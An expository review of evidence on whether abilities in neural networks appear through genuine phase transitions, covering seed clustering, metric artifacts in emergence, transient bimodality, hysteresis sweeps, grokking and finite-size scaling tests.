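Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so the team started from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then continued training the whole model on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 80 restarts of the smaller model ended near 0% accuracy. At 10%, the restarts formed two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or more. The larger model's restarts all reached that level with only 10% MMLU questions and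 formed two clusters with fewer, though that comparison used only 20 restarts per mixture.

Guessing gives 25% on such questions, so a score of 0% means the model failed to produce valid answers. The two clusters therefore mainly separate models that had relearned the answer format from models that hadn't. This is a real difference in behaviour, but relearning the format is simpler than knowing the answers. The restarts also shared most of their initial weights, so they may have varied less than independent runs would.

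A third experiment concerned English grammar. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front. A network might instead learn to move the first auxiliary in the sentence, "doesn't". All the question examples in training fitted both rules, but other training sentences contained indirect evidence about which was correct. When 90% of this evidence favoured the correct rule, networks with three layers clustered around 70% on test sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most of the 80 seeds scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger networks were more divided in this experiment because they had the capacity to apply either rule consistently.

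### Can the metric create the jump?

A simpler explanation of sudden abilities is that researchers measure them badly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that one can't predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that a harsh metric can make a smooth improvement look like a jump.

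Their model starts from the observation that loss falls smoothly with size. If a model with $N$ weights has a loss per token of $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ negative, it gives the correct token the probability

$$p = \exp\!\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big).$$

If an answer counts only when all $L$ of its tokens are right, and each token is independently right with probability $p$, accuracy is about $p^L$. For a five-token answer, accuracy is 3%, 17%, 59% and 95% when $p$ is 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. The expected number of wrong tokens, $L(1-p)$, falls steadily over the same values of $p$, from 2.5 to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.05.

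GPT-3 behaved as this predicts on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy rose abruptly with model size, while the number of token edits needed to correct the answer fell gradually. When the team tested on more problems, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only when the correct option is ranked first. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

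This is good evidence that metrics caused many of the published jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that metrics caused every jump, and they wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities. Their GPT-3 test had only four models, one per size, so it could not have revealed clusters across seeds.

Critics have objected to some of the replacement metrics, including the Brier score, the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the correct answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that this score can improve even if the model learns nothing about the questions. With four options, a model that always answers A with certainty averages 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25% averages 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores twice as well, although neither uses the question. A smooth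 curve under this metric could therefore hide a later, sudden rise in the ability to tell right options from wrong ones. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, the jumps remain after the metric is changed.

A metric can also split seeds into clusters. The addition task above requires 40 correct digits in a row. An error rate of 10% per digit gives an accuracy of 1.5%, a rate of 1% gives 67%, and a rate of 0.1% gives 96%. If error rates were spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, accuracies would still cluster near 0% and 100%. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The addition runs still formed two clusters, while the failed counting runs formed a broad bump. For the smaller Qwen model at 10% MMLU data, the dip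 test on this loss gave p < 0.001. The loss on ordinary training text had a single smooth peak across the same kind of restarts.

So these clusters are not an artifact of harsh metrics. But even a continuous metric can give misleading peaks, because stretching or compressing its scale can create or remove them. The share of runs that fall between two given results is more reliable evidence, because it stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of results.

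### Abilities that arrive at random times

Besides the continuation of a repeated string, Baherwani and colleagues tracked three skills in the Pythia models during training: repeating a word fragment seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people receives something in a sentence. These skills also appeared at random times, and on average earlier in larger models.

The probability of the correct token also rose sharply, and the team cites this as evidence against the metric explanation because probability varies continuously. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because probability is the exponential of minus the loss. If the loss on that token falls steadily from 12 to 6, the probability rises only from 0.000006 to 0.0025, which would look flat on a plot from 0 to 1.

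For each model, the team took the first checkpoint with the ability and the checkpoint just before it. They recorded each attention head's attention pattern in the later checkpoint and imposed it on the same head in the earlier one, leaving the head's other computations unchanged. They ranked the heads by their effect and did this for up to 16 at once. This produced most of the increase in the correct token's probability that normally occurred between the two checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what the ability needed but lacked the right attention patterns.

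Choosing the heads by their effect on the same prompt makes a strong result more likely. But when the team repeated the ranking for the largest model with other prompts, the top heads overlapped almost five times as much as random sets would.

The team also trained small transformers to predict grids of cells that evolve by simple local rules. With 512 cells in each state, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the team pushed the attention towards the right cells, the period without progress lasted only about 100 steps. A network can therefore seem incapable of learning a task only because its attention isn't yet on the right inputs.

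Baherwani and colleagues suggest that Zhao and colleagues found higher success rates in larger models because larger models acquire abilities earlier. Suppose, for example, that training always stops at step 10,000, and that the step at which a run acquires an ability is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2,000. If the mean falls from 12,000 to 11,000, 10,000, 9,000 and 8,000 as models grow, the success rate rises from 16% to 31%, 50%, 69% and 84%. A gradual fall in the mean alone is therefore enough to switch the most common result from failure to success midway through the series.

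### Two peaks without two stable states

The same reasoning undermines the step from two clusters to a discontinuous transition. Take the middle case, with a mean arrival time of 10,000 steps, and suppose that each switch takes 200 steps. At step 10,000, a run is in the middle of its switch only if the switch began within the last 200 steps. The share of such runs is about

$$200 \times \frac{1}{2{,}000\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.04 .$$

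About 4% of the runs are partway through the transition, and the rest are split almost evenly between runs that have not started it and runs that have finished it. A histogram at this step has two sharp peaks, although every run will end in the same state.

Physicists have known this effect since at least 1984, when Frankowicz, Malek-Mansour and Nicolis studied systems that change slowly for a long time and then switch abruptly to one final state. They called the result *transient bimodality*. In *The Origins of Transient Bimodality*, Öcal, Sukys and colleagues (2026) derive a rule of thumb that two peaks appear at some point if the spread of the waiting times is at least about as large as the typical duration of the switch. In the example above, the spread is ten times the duration. They demonstrate the effect with a counter that can only go down, from 100 to 0, at random moments. If the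 counter speeds up as it approaches zero, the distribution of its values across many repetitions has two peaks for a while, even though it has nowhere to get stuck along the way.

The two-layer linear network without weight decay behaves in the same way. Its learned product $u$ follows the S-shaped curve from the previous section, which is equivalent to

$$\ln\frac{u}{s-u} = \ln\frac{u_0}{s-u_0} + 2st .$$

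Training adds the same amount to the left-hand side in every run, so differences between seeds in $\ln u_0$ persist unchanged. If $\ln u_0$ is normally distributed across seeds, the distribution of $u$ halfway through learning has two peaks when the standard deviation of $\ln u_0$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}$. At that threshold, starting values typically differ from the median by a factor of about four. The unlearned state is unstable in this network, so these two peaks arise without coexistence. In a wide network, many random weights contribute to the starting value, so the relative differences between seeds should be smaller and the two peaks may never form.

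A system with only one stable state can show two peaks in its distribution of states, even after it has settled into a steady pattern. In *Mapping the distinct origins of bimodality in a classic model*, Abbott and Dakos (2020) simulated two competing species under random disturbances. Two peaks appeared when each species could permanently exclude the other, as expected, but also when coexistence was the only stable state, because disturbances sometimes carried the system close to a saddle, where it lingered. Similar noise levels produced both patterns, and Abbott and Dakos conclude that observations of the populations alone can't establish how many stable states there are.

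### Telling the two explanations apart

The most direct test is to train for longer. In the numerical example, only 2.3% of runs have still not made the transition at step 14,000, and only 0.1% at step 16,000. If the lower cluster is a stable state, most of its runs should stay there, although noise may carry some of them over the barrier.

The learning rate has to stay well above zero during this test, because otherwise the weights barely move and a late run looks just like a trapped one. Zhao and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate and stopped their counting runs at 10,000 steps and their addition runs at 30,000. They trained until the networks had mastered the training lengths, but the networks might still have learned to handle longer sequences with more training. The same doubt applies to the Qwen restarts because they lasted only two or five passes over the data.

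The grammar experiment is a better candidate for real coexistence. Training lasted 600,000 steps, and a network that consistently applied the wrong rule still answered every training question correctly, so there were no training errors to push it toward the right rule. Continuing those runs at a constant learning rate would still be worthwhile.

The distribution of switching times also helps distinguish escape over a barrier from slow, hidden progress. If a run needs noise to cross a single barrier, its chance of escape is about the same at every step. Waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, in which early escapes are the most common and the standard deviation equals the mean. Slow, hidden progress produces hardly any early switches.

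In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) measured this distribution on a task called sparse parity. The network receives a string of random bits and must report whether an odd or even number of ones occurs among a few of them, without being told which few matter. Training curves show a long plateau and then a sudden drop in error. Across a million runs, some took very long, but none finished much sooner than the median. If SGD were searching at random, many would have. When the team restarted training from the same initial weights with different random data, the drop came at nearly the same time, so the starting weights largely determined when a run would succeed. The team also proved for a simplified network that SGD makes steady progress during the plateau. Two clusters at a fixed step in this task would therefore be runs that had already reached the drop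 and runs that had not reached it yet.

A lack of early switches doesn't rule out noise-driven crossing, because a run may have to cross several barriers. With 25 equally difficult barriers in a row, the standard deviation would be a fifth of the mean, as in the example with a mean of 10,000 steps and a standard deviation of 2,000. Restarting from the same weights with new data is more informative, since noise-driven crossings should happen at different times in each restart.

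Finally, researchers can look at larger systems and compare how long the two clusters persist. A deeper valley between the peaks is not enough to show that two stable states coexist. In the model of Öcal and colleagues, a longer countdown made the two peaks more distinct, but they lasted for a smaller fraction of the total time. If two stable states coexist, the valley should also deepen in a larger system, but the clusters should last longer because the barrier is harder to cross.

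This is difficult when model size is the control parameter, as in most of the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, because a larger model is also at a different point in the transition. It is easier to vary a separate quantity, such as the fraction of data used for training, and repeat the experiment at several model sizes, as researchers have done for modular addition (see the section on fluctuation peaks).

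### How many seeds are enough

If each run is equally likely to land in either cluster, three runs with different seeds will all land in the same one a quarter of the time. Many experiments use hardly more seeds than that. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) reports that a small language model trained to imitate a larger one either learned its task or collapsed, depending on the seed. It used three to six seeds per configuration. According to the paper, this is enough to show that collapse happens, but not how often.

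To have a 95% chance of getting at least five runs in each cluster, an experimenter needs 17 seeds if the runs split evenly, 34 if the smaller cluster holds a quarter of them, and 89 if it holds a tenth. *PolyPythias* used ten seeds per size, which would miss a cluster that holds a tenth of the runs about a third of the time. A few outlying runs also don't necessarily represent a second state. *PolyPythias* found two outliers in final accuracy among its 50 runs, but they were also the only two in which the loss suddenly spiked during training, so they may be runs that went wrong.

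Showing that the gap is empty takes more seeds than finding the clusters. If none of ten runs falls in the gap, up to 26% of all runs could still fall there, at 95% confidence. With 80 runs the upper limit is 3.7%, and with 200 it is 1.5%. Eighty seeds would therefore be just enough to rule out the 4% in the snapshot example. But if the switch took 20 steps instead of 200, only 0.4% of runs would be in the gap, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 750 seeds. It usually takes less compute to save frequent checkpoints of fewer runs and record when each one switches.

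## Hysteresis: does the result depend on the path?

When results across seeds form two clusters, the networks may be in different stable states, or some may just be slower to reach the same state. A more direct test is to start a network in a chosen state and see whether it stays there. A system shows *hysteresis* if its final state depends on the direction from which the control parameter reached its value.

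### The sweep

The experimenter trains a network at a small regularisation strength $\beta$ until it stops changing, raises $\beta$ slightly, and continues training from the current weights (a *warm start*, as opposed to a fresh start from random weights). After many such steps up to a large $\beta$, the experimenter lowers $\beta$ in the same way and compares the upward and downward curves.

In the three-layer example with a feature of strength 0.8, the network loses the feature at the fold, $\beta = 0.351$, as $\beta$ increases. When $\beta$ is then decreased without noise, the network doesn't regain the feature until $\beta$ is practically zero. The curves for increasing and decreasing $\beta$ enclose an area of about 0.20. With two layers, both curves should follow $s - \beta$ and enclose no area.

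A version that needs less compute compares warm and fresh starts at a few values of $\beta$. It can show that two states coexist, but it doesn't locate both ends of the range of $\beta$ where they do.

### Loops without two stable states

Any system that needs time to adjust lags behind a moving control parameter. For example, the two-layer network's product should be 0.5 at $\beta = 0.3$. If $\beta$ changes by 0.01 per unit of time, the product lags by about 0.01 in each sweep direction, so the upward and downward curves lie about 0.02 apart even though there is only one learned state to follow. A sweep ten times slower reduces the gap to about 0.002.

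The remedy is therefore to repeat the sweep at several speeds. Physicists describe the loop area $A$ at sweep rate $R$ by

$$A = A_0 + kR^{\gamma},$$

where $A_0$ is the area that remains in a very slow sweep. Kundu, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic hysteresis at a noisy saddle-node shows power-law scaling but nonuniversal exponent*, measured such loops in a thin film that turns from metal to insulator at around 145 K when cooled and back at around 160 K when heated. They varied the rate from 0.2 to 50 K per minute and found $\gamma \approx 1/3$. Theory without noise predicts 2/3, and their simulations gave values as low as 0.2 when they added noise. The exponent matters in practice. To cut the excess area to a tenth, an experimenter has to slow the sweep 32-fold if $\gamma = 2/3$, but 100,000-fold if $\gamma = 0.2$.

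The sweep also has to be wide enough. Berglund and Gentz (2001), in *The effect of additive noise on dynamical hysteresis*, studied a system that has two stable states over a range of the swept parameter, with a fold at each end of that range. They showed that without noise, as the sweep gets slower, the loop's area shrinks to zero if the sweep turns back before the folds and to a fixed nonzero value if it passes them.

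Sweeping $\beta$ more slowly doesn't remove every false loop. Suppose we sweep the two-layer network up to $\beta = 1.0$ and back. While $\beta$ is above 0.8, the weight keeps shrinking exponentially, and on the way back it must regrow by the same factor before it becomes visible, which happens only at $\beta \approx 0.52$. A slower sweep lengthens the shrinking and the regrowth equally, so the loop remains even though the transition is continuous. The usual rule, training until the loss stops changing, doesn't help because the loss is flat while the weight is tiny.

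Adding a small random perturbation to the weights at each step solves this problem. If the sweep is slow, the feature then regrows soon after $\beta$ falls below 0.8, whereas a metastable state persists despite the perturbations. SGD noise can't be relied on to do the same, because in a linear network without bias terms (adjustable constants added in each layer), each layer's gradient contains the other layers' weights as factors, so the noise vanishes as the weights approach zero.

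### Noise can erase the loop

Noise causes the opposite error when it carries the network over the barrier during the sweep. The average time to cross grows roughly as $e^{\Delta V/T}$, where $\Delta V$ is the barrier height and $T$ is the effective temperature. In the three-layer example at $\beta = 0.295$, this factor is about 9 for $T = 0.01$ and more than two billion for $T = 0.001$. At the higher temperature, a slow sweep would give nearly the same average curve in both directions, even though the loss has two valleys.

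In a noisy system, a hysteresis loop that shrinks to zero as the sweep slows doesn't prove that there is only one stable state. *Dynamic hysteresis in an autocatalytic reaction network* (2026) describes a noisy chemical system with two stable states. Its loop vanishes in the limit of slow sweeps and is largest at an intermediate sweep speed.

The best evidence for two states is a hysteresis loop whose area stays nearly constant over a range of sweep speeds. In that range, the sweep is slow enough for the network to settle within a valley but too fast for noise to carry it out. Larger minibatches should widen the range greatly, because they reduce the noise, and the time it takes to escape a valley depends exponentially on the noise level. Larger minibatches should have little effect on ordinary lag.

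### Trapping linear networks on purpose

Ersoy and Wiesner changed $\beta$ to put networks into a chosen state. Their three-layer linear networks had 170 weights and two features to learn, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. A network starting from random weights learned both in about 10 epochs (passes through the training data). They also trained networks at a $\beta$ just high enough to destroy the weaker feature, then lowered $\beta$ to 0.32. These networks lacked the feature for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly regained it. Networks that had lost both features needed more than 7,000 epochs to regain the first and over 10,000 to regain both.

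The data and the final $\beta$ were the same in all three cases, so the starting state alone changed the delay by a factor of several hundred or more. This is strong evidence of path dependence. Ersoy and Wiesner conclude that SGD noise eventually drives the network over a barrier, and that grokking could work in the same way. To test this, they fitted escape times $\tau$ to the law for noise-driven escape,

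$$\ln \tau = \ln \tau_0 + \frac{\Delta E}{T}, \qquad T \propto \frac{\eta}{B},$$

where $\Delta E$ is the effective barrier, $\eta$ the learning rate and $B$ the minibatch size. The logarithm of the escape time should thus rise in a straight line with $B/\eta$. It did so with $R^2 = 0.991$, over five learning rates with 50 seeds each.

The fit is limited evidence of noise-driven escape over a barrier, because only the learning rate varied. A process without a barrier takes a number of epochs inversely proportional to the learning rate, and a straight-line fit to its epoch counts at the same five rates would give $R^2 = 0.91$. Varying the minibatch size would be a better test, because the time for noise-driven escape depends exponentially on it, while the time for slow, noise-free progress hardly depends on it.

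The slope is also puzzling because it implies a barrier of 0.15, whereas the worked example gives 0.028 at $\beta = 0.32$ and the team's own calculation gives even less. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the gap to the shape of the loss in the network's many other directions, but in their formula that shape moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. It is unclear, too, how SGD noise could free a network that has lost both features, since this noise should go to zero as the weights do. Bias terms or some other detail of the training program may have freed it.

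In another experiment, they trained on only 25 examples at $\beta = 0.0025$, starting without the weaker feature. Held-out error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply, as in grokking. But the stated minibatch size was 64, and if every step used all 25 examples, there was no SGD noise and the delay had another cause. Slow growth of the weight could explain it. In the worked example at this $\beta$, the top of the barrier is at a weight of only 0.003. A leftover weight of 0.01 would already be past it and would take about 150 units of time to grow, or 1,500 steps at the learning rate of 0.1 used here.

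### Nonlinear networks and transformers

Path dependence also appears in small nonlinear networks. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 15 neurons to predict one random variable from two others that were correlated with it. Networks warm-started at successively larger $\beta$ stayed in the learned state up to a higher $\beta$ than networks trained from scratch. Near the transition, some networks trained from scratch reached the learned state, while others ended with weights near zero. These results agree with the three-layer example, but the evidence is limited to plotted errors, and the runs in each state are not counted.

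Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, swept $\beta$ upwards in a larger network that recognises handwritten digits. They found five pronounced jumps, and at each one the network lost the ability to recognise one or more digits. Three networks with different starting weights gave indistinguishable curves. Raising the learning rate tenfold left the jumps in the same places, which suggests that noise wasn't pushing the network out of its states early. But they don't report sweeping $\beta$ back down, so the size of any hysteresis loop is unknown.

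The result does not always depend on the path. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) describes networks that reconstruct flames from laser measurements. Halfway through training, the team raised the regularisation strength a hundredfold in one group of ten networks and lowered it by the same factor in another. Both groups quickly began to follow the same path as networks trained at the final value throughout.

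For transformers, most of the evidence comes from networks trained from scratch. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) trains 1,890 separate one-block transformers to map which combinations of learning rate and weight decay lead to memorising and which lead to grokking. The map has a clear boundary, but these runs don't test whether a network that has already generalised would keep its solution if its settings were moved into the memorising region.

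*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) tests the transition in reverse, with dataset size as the control parameter. Its theory predicts a critical dataset size at which the generalising and memorising solutions are equally efficient. When the team trained grokked networks further on much less data than this, the networks went back to memorising and lost most of their held-out accuracy, an effect the team calls "ungrokking". This shows that grokking is reversible, but reversal can happen with or without hysteresis. Testing for hysteresis would require comparing the dataset size at which grokked networks revert with the size at which fresh networks start to grok, and checking whether any gap survives longer training.

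### Does grokking involve a barrier?

The strongest theoretical case for a barrier comes from Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They studied networks trained with weight decay and added noise until their statistics stopped changing. In one of their two models, the order parameter $\Phi$ measures how closely a neuron's weights match the direction that the network has to discover. Its probability has the form

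$$p(\Phi) \propto e^{-d\,S(\Phi)},$$

where $d$ is the input dimension and $S$ is a function with one or more valleys. At first the only valley that matters is at $\Phi = 0$. With more data or less noise, valleys near $\Phi = \pm 1$ become equally deep, and some neurons move into them.

Each neuron that moves reduces the remaining error, which makes moving less advantageous for the others. The network therefore passes through a mixed phase, like vapour containing droplets, in which individual neurons jump but the network's output changes gradually. In experiments with 200 networks at each of several sizes, the transition became sharper as the networks and datasets grew, as the theory predicts.

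Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, reached the opposite conclusion for one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 67. They estimated the entropy of each combination of training loss and held-out accuracy, meaning the logarithm of the volume of weights that produce that combination. They found no dip in entropy between memorising and generalising, and the most common accuracy changed continuously with training loss. A barrier between the two should make networks with low training loss and intermediate accuracy rare.

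"Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?" compares grokking to glass. A liquid that cools too quickly freezes into a disordered state and then rearranges itself very slowly. Similarly, the optimiser lowers the training loss so fast that the network memorises the training data, then drifts towards the generalising solutions, which are far more numerous. This drift can be slow even without a barrier.

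The two results don't directly contradict each other. Rubin and colleagues varied data, noise and network width at equilibrium, not training time, and one of their approximations removes the gap between training and held-out performance that defines grokking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different architectures and data explain the disagreement. Their own method could also miss a barrier between two regions of weights, because it adds up all networks with the same loss and accuracy, and the two regions could overlap in both numbers.

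Experiments without noise support the slow-drift explanation, at least for modular arithmetic. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* trained 1,890 transformers on the full training set at every step, so SGD noise can't have carried them over a barrier. Many still grokked, typically after about $0.92/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Weight decay alone would shrink a weight to about a third of its size in roughly the same time.

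*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) traces the delay in grokking to a component of the weights that doesn't affect the training predictions and that weight decay slowly removes. The component's measured decay rate matched the theory to within 0.01% in 36 combinations of settings, and enlarging the component postponed grokking by the predicted number of steps.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that the loss curves downwards in some direction at the memorising state, so this state is a saddle rather than a protected minimum. But the curvature was most negative in networks without weight decay, which never generalised, so following a direction that lowers the training loss evidently doesn't have to lead to the general rule.

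Barriers therefore seem to exist in deep linear networks with weight decay, but the original form of grokking probably doesn't depend on crossing one. A warm-started sweep at several speeds would test this. If grokking is slow relaxation, the hysteresis loop should keep shrinking as the sweep slows, though possibly too slowly for an experimenter to see it close.

### Why nobody sweeps large models

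If a sweep has 20 steps in each direction and each step takes 1% of the compute of a full training run, the whole sweep takes 0.4 runs' worth of compute. Adding sweeps that are 10 and 100 times slower brings the total to about 44 runs, which is feasible for a small network but not for a frontier model.

Large language models also don't fit the protocol well. Developers usually stop training long before the weights settle, and they lower the learning rate towards the end, which freezes the model in its current state. Model size, the control parameter that matters most for forecasting, is hard to sweep because a larger network has weights with no counterpart in the smaller one. Even for weight decay, *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) covers only models of up to 85 million weights trained on modular arithmetic, and leaves language models to later work.

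Testing for hysteresis takes less compute in fine-tuning. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tested Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. The control parameter was the strength of the preference term. One group of models trained for 200 steps at a strength of 0.01, and the other trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. On three logic questions, the average margin in favour of the correct answer was +0.29 for the first group and −0.12 for the second. The second group's margin was lower for all five seeds.

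Pollanen calls this hysteresis, but the second group also had twice as much training, which could have caused the decline by itself. A control group with 400 steps at 0.01 would separate the two effects. The difference could also be ordinary lag, because 200 steps may be too few for a model to settle. Training both groups for several times longer at 0.01 would show whether the gap closes.

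## Fluctuation peaks and how they grow with system size

A hysteresis sweep follows one network as its settings change. Researchers can also train many separate networks at each setting and measure how much the order parameter varies between them. This variation usually peaks near a transition, but it also peaks in a crossover. To tell the two apart, researchers repeat the measurement at several system sizes, a method physicists call *finite-size scaling*.

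### Two ways to measure susceptibility

The *susceptibility* of an order parameter $m$ is a measure of how easily $m$ changes. An experimenter can push the system slightly and record how far $m$ moves, or leave it alone and record how much $m$ fluctuates. Suppose that $m$ is an average over $N$ units, that the push adds a term $-hNm$ to the loss $V$, and that noise makes the system visit each state with a probability proportional to $e^{-V/T}$. Then the two measurements agree:

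$$\chi = \frac{d\langle m\rangle}{dh} = \frac{N}{T}\,\mathrm{Var}(m),$$

where angle brackets stand for an average.

When a single weight sits in a valley of the loss with curvature $k$, noise at temperature $T$ gives it a variance of $T/k$, and a push $h$ moves its resting point by $h/k$. If the valley flattens, as it does at the continuous transition of the two-layer network, the variance and the shift grow by the same factor.

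Multiplying the variance of $m$ by $N$ makes systems of different sizes comparable. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that relative fluctuations in most large systems shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The variance of $m$ then shrinks as $1/N$, so $N\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$ stays constant. If $N\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$ grows with $N$, the units are fluctuating together.

### Why a single peak proves nothing

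In the earlier example of a crossover, $N$ units switch independently. If each is in the learned state with probability $q$, and $m$ is the share of learned units, then $N\,\mathrm{Var}(m) = q(1-q)$. As regularisation weakens and $q$ rises from 0 to 1, this quantity has a clear peak of 0.25 at $q = 0.5$, but the height of the peak does not depend on $N$.

If all the units have to switch together, $m$ is either 0 or 1, and its variance at $q = 0.5$ is 0.25 for any $N$. The peak of $N\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$ is then $N/4$, which is 25 for a hundred units and 250,000 for a million.

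### Finite-size scaling step by step

The first step is to choose a measure of system size and an order parameter. Increasing the size should produce a larger system of the same kind. For a magnet, the natural measure of size is the number of atoms. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) uses the number of neurons in an associative memory, a network that stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. Each neuron plays much the same role as an atom in a magnet.

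The next step is to plot the order parameter against the control parameter $g$ at each size and see whether the change gets sharper as size increases. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends estimating how the width of the transition shrinks.

Sharpening alone doesn't show that the curves are converging on one critical value $g_c$. To check this, physicists use the *Binder cumulant*,

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\,\langle m^2\rangle^2} .$$

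For a magnet whose magnetisation $m$ can point either way, $U$ is 0 if $m$ follows a bell curve around zero and 2/3 if $m$ always has the same magnitude. Near a transition, the typical size of $m$ often scales as $N^{-b}$, while the shape of its distribution depends only on $(g - g_c)N^{a}$. The factor $N^{-b}$ cancels in the ratio that defines $U$, and $(g - g_c)N^{a}$ is zero at $g = g_c$ for every $N$, so the curves for all sizes cross there. Curves for very small systems can miss this crossing point slightly because of corrections that shrink as $N$ grows.

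If the curves cross, the next step is to check whether the peak in $N\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$ keeps growing with $N$. Under the same scaling, the peak height is proportional to $N^{1-2b}$. In a discontinuous transition $m$ jumps by a fixed amount, so $b = 0$ and the peak grows in proportion to $N$. In a continuous transition $b$ is positive and the peak grows more slowly. The difference can be small enough that telling the two apart takes a wide range of sizes. For a two-dimensional magnet the exponent is 7/8, so a tenfold larger system has a peak 7.5 times as high, compared with 10 times for a discontinuous transition.

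| Kind of change | Peak of $N\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$ | Width of the transition | Distribution of $m$ at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Levels off | Levels off | Usually one peak |
| Continuous | Grows more slowly than $N$ | Shrinks as a power of $N$ | No gap that empties as $N$ grows |
| Discontinuous | Grows in proportion to $N$ | Shrinks as $1/N$ | Two peaks with an emptying gap |

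Physicists rule out a crossover before asking whether a transition is continuous or discontinuous, because the question only makes sense if there is a transition. *Frustration without Glass* (2026), which simulates a network model from physics, follows this order. The curves for different system sizes crossed at a common point and the fluctuation peak grew with system size, which counted against a crossover. That peak grew more slowly than the system, and the distribution had a single peak, which pointed to a continuous transition. The position of the fluctuation peak also shifts with system size, so *Probing Criticality Using GMM-Based Potentials* (2026) takes the critical value from the crossing rather than the peak.

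### A test with a known answer

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, applied the Binder test to a network for which theory predicts the critical value. A linear network with one layer starts from random weights and learns to reproduce a target matrix that contains a single pattern. One training step of size $\epsilon$ multiplies the random weights by $1-\epsilon$ and adds $\epsilon$ times the target. The pattern stands out from the remaining randomness only if $\epsilon$ exceeds a critical value $\epsilon_c$, given by

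$$\frac{\epsilon_c}{1-\epsilon_c} = \sigma\, r^{1/4},$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the starting weights and $r$ is the ratio of rows to columns in the weight matrix. For $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, the critical step size is 0.457.

The order parameter is the squared overlap between the pattern and the strongest direction in the weights, which is 1 for perfect alignment. For an infinitely large matrix, Park and colleagues' formula gives an overlap of zero up to $\epsilon = 0.457$, then 0.12 at 0.47, 0.33 at 0.5 and 0.74 at 0.6, so the transition is continuous. They also simulated matrices with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 rows. The Binder curves for the four sizes crossed at one point, and the fitted critical step size agreed with the prediction.

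So the method can work on a learning system, at least for one step of a linear network whose size is obvious.

### The test applied to grokking

Bi and colleagues applied finite-size scaling to grokking, where the answer is not known from theory. They trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo a prime $p$ and used $p$ as the system size. Increasing $p$ gives the network more numbers to distinguish without changing the architecture or optimiser. The control parameter was $f$, the fraction of the $p^2$ possible sums used for training.

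Their order parameter describes the network's internal activity on held-out examples:

$$m = \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{variance along the five strongest directions}}{\text{variance along all other directions}}\right).$$

The spectral head–tail contrast rises when the activity concentrates in a few directions. Earlier work on modular arithmetic had linked this concentration to generalisation. Each run's value is the average over its last 40 measurements, which cover about 1,000 steps.

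The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination, or 6,500 runs. The change in $m$ got sharper as $p$ increased, and the Binder curves crossed near $f = 0.39$. In a second sweep, with six primes from 149 to 397 and eleven fractions between 0.36 and 0.46, the crossing was at 0.418, and the spread between crossings fell from 0.057 to 0.019. Neither sweep showed a significant drift in the crossing with $p$. In the first sweep, the curves for subtraction and multiplication also crossed, at somewhat larger fractions than those for addition.

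The crossings are the strongest part of the evidence, but they may look more consistent than they are. Two noisy curves can cross several times, and Bi and colleagues kept only the crossings on what they judged to be the main branch. All 50 seeds at a given $p$ and $f$ also shared one split of the data, so an unusually easy split would shift all their results together.

To rule out a crossover, they fitted the height of the fluctuation peak with a power of $p$, which grows without limit, and with a curve proportional to $1 - e^{-bp}$, which levels off. They compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion,

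$$\text{AIC} = n \ln(SS/n) + 2k,$$

where $n$ is the number of data points, $SS$ the sum of squared errors and $k$ the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. The power law won by 11.4 in the first sweep and by 16.8 in the second. If each prime contributed one point, its squared error was 2.4 times smaller in the first sweep and 16 times smaller in the second.

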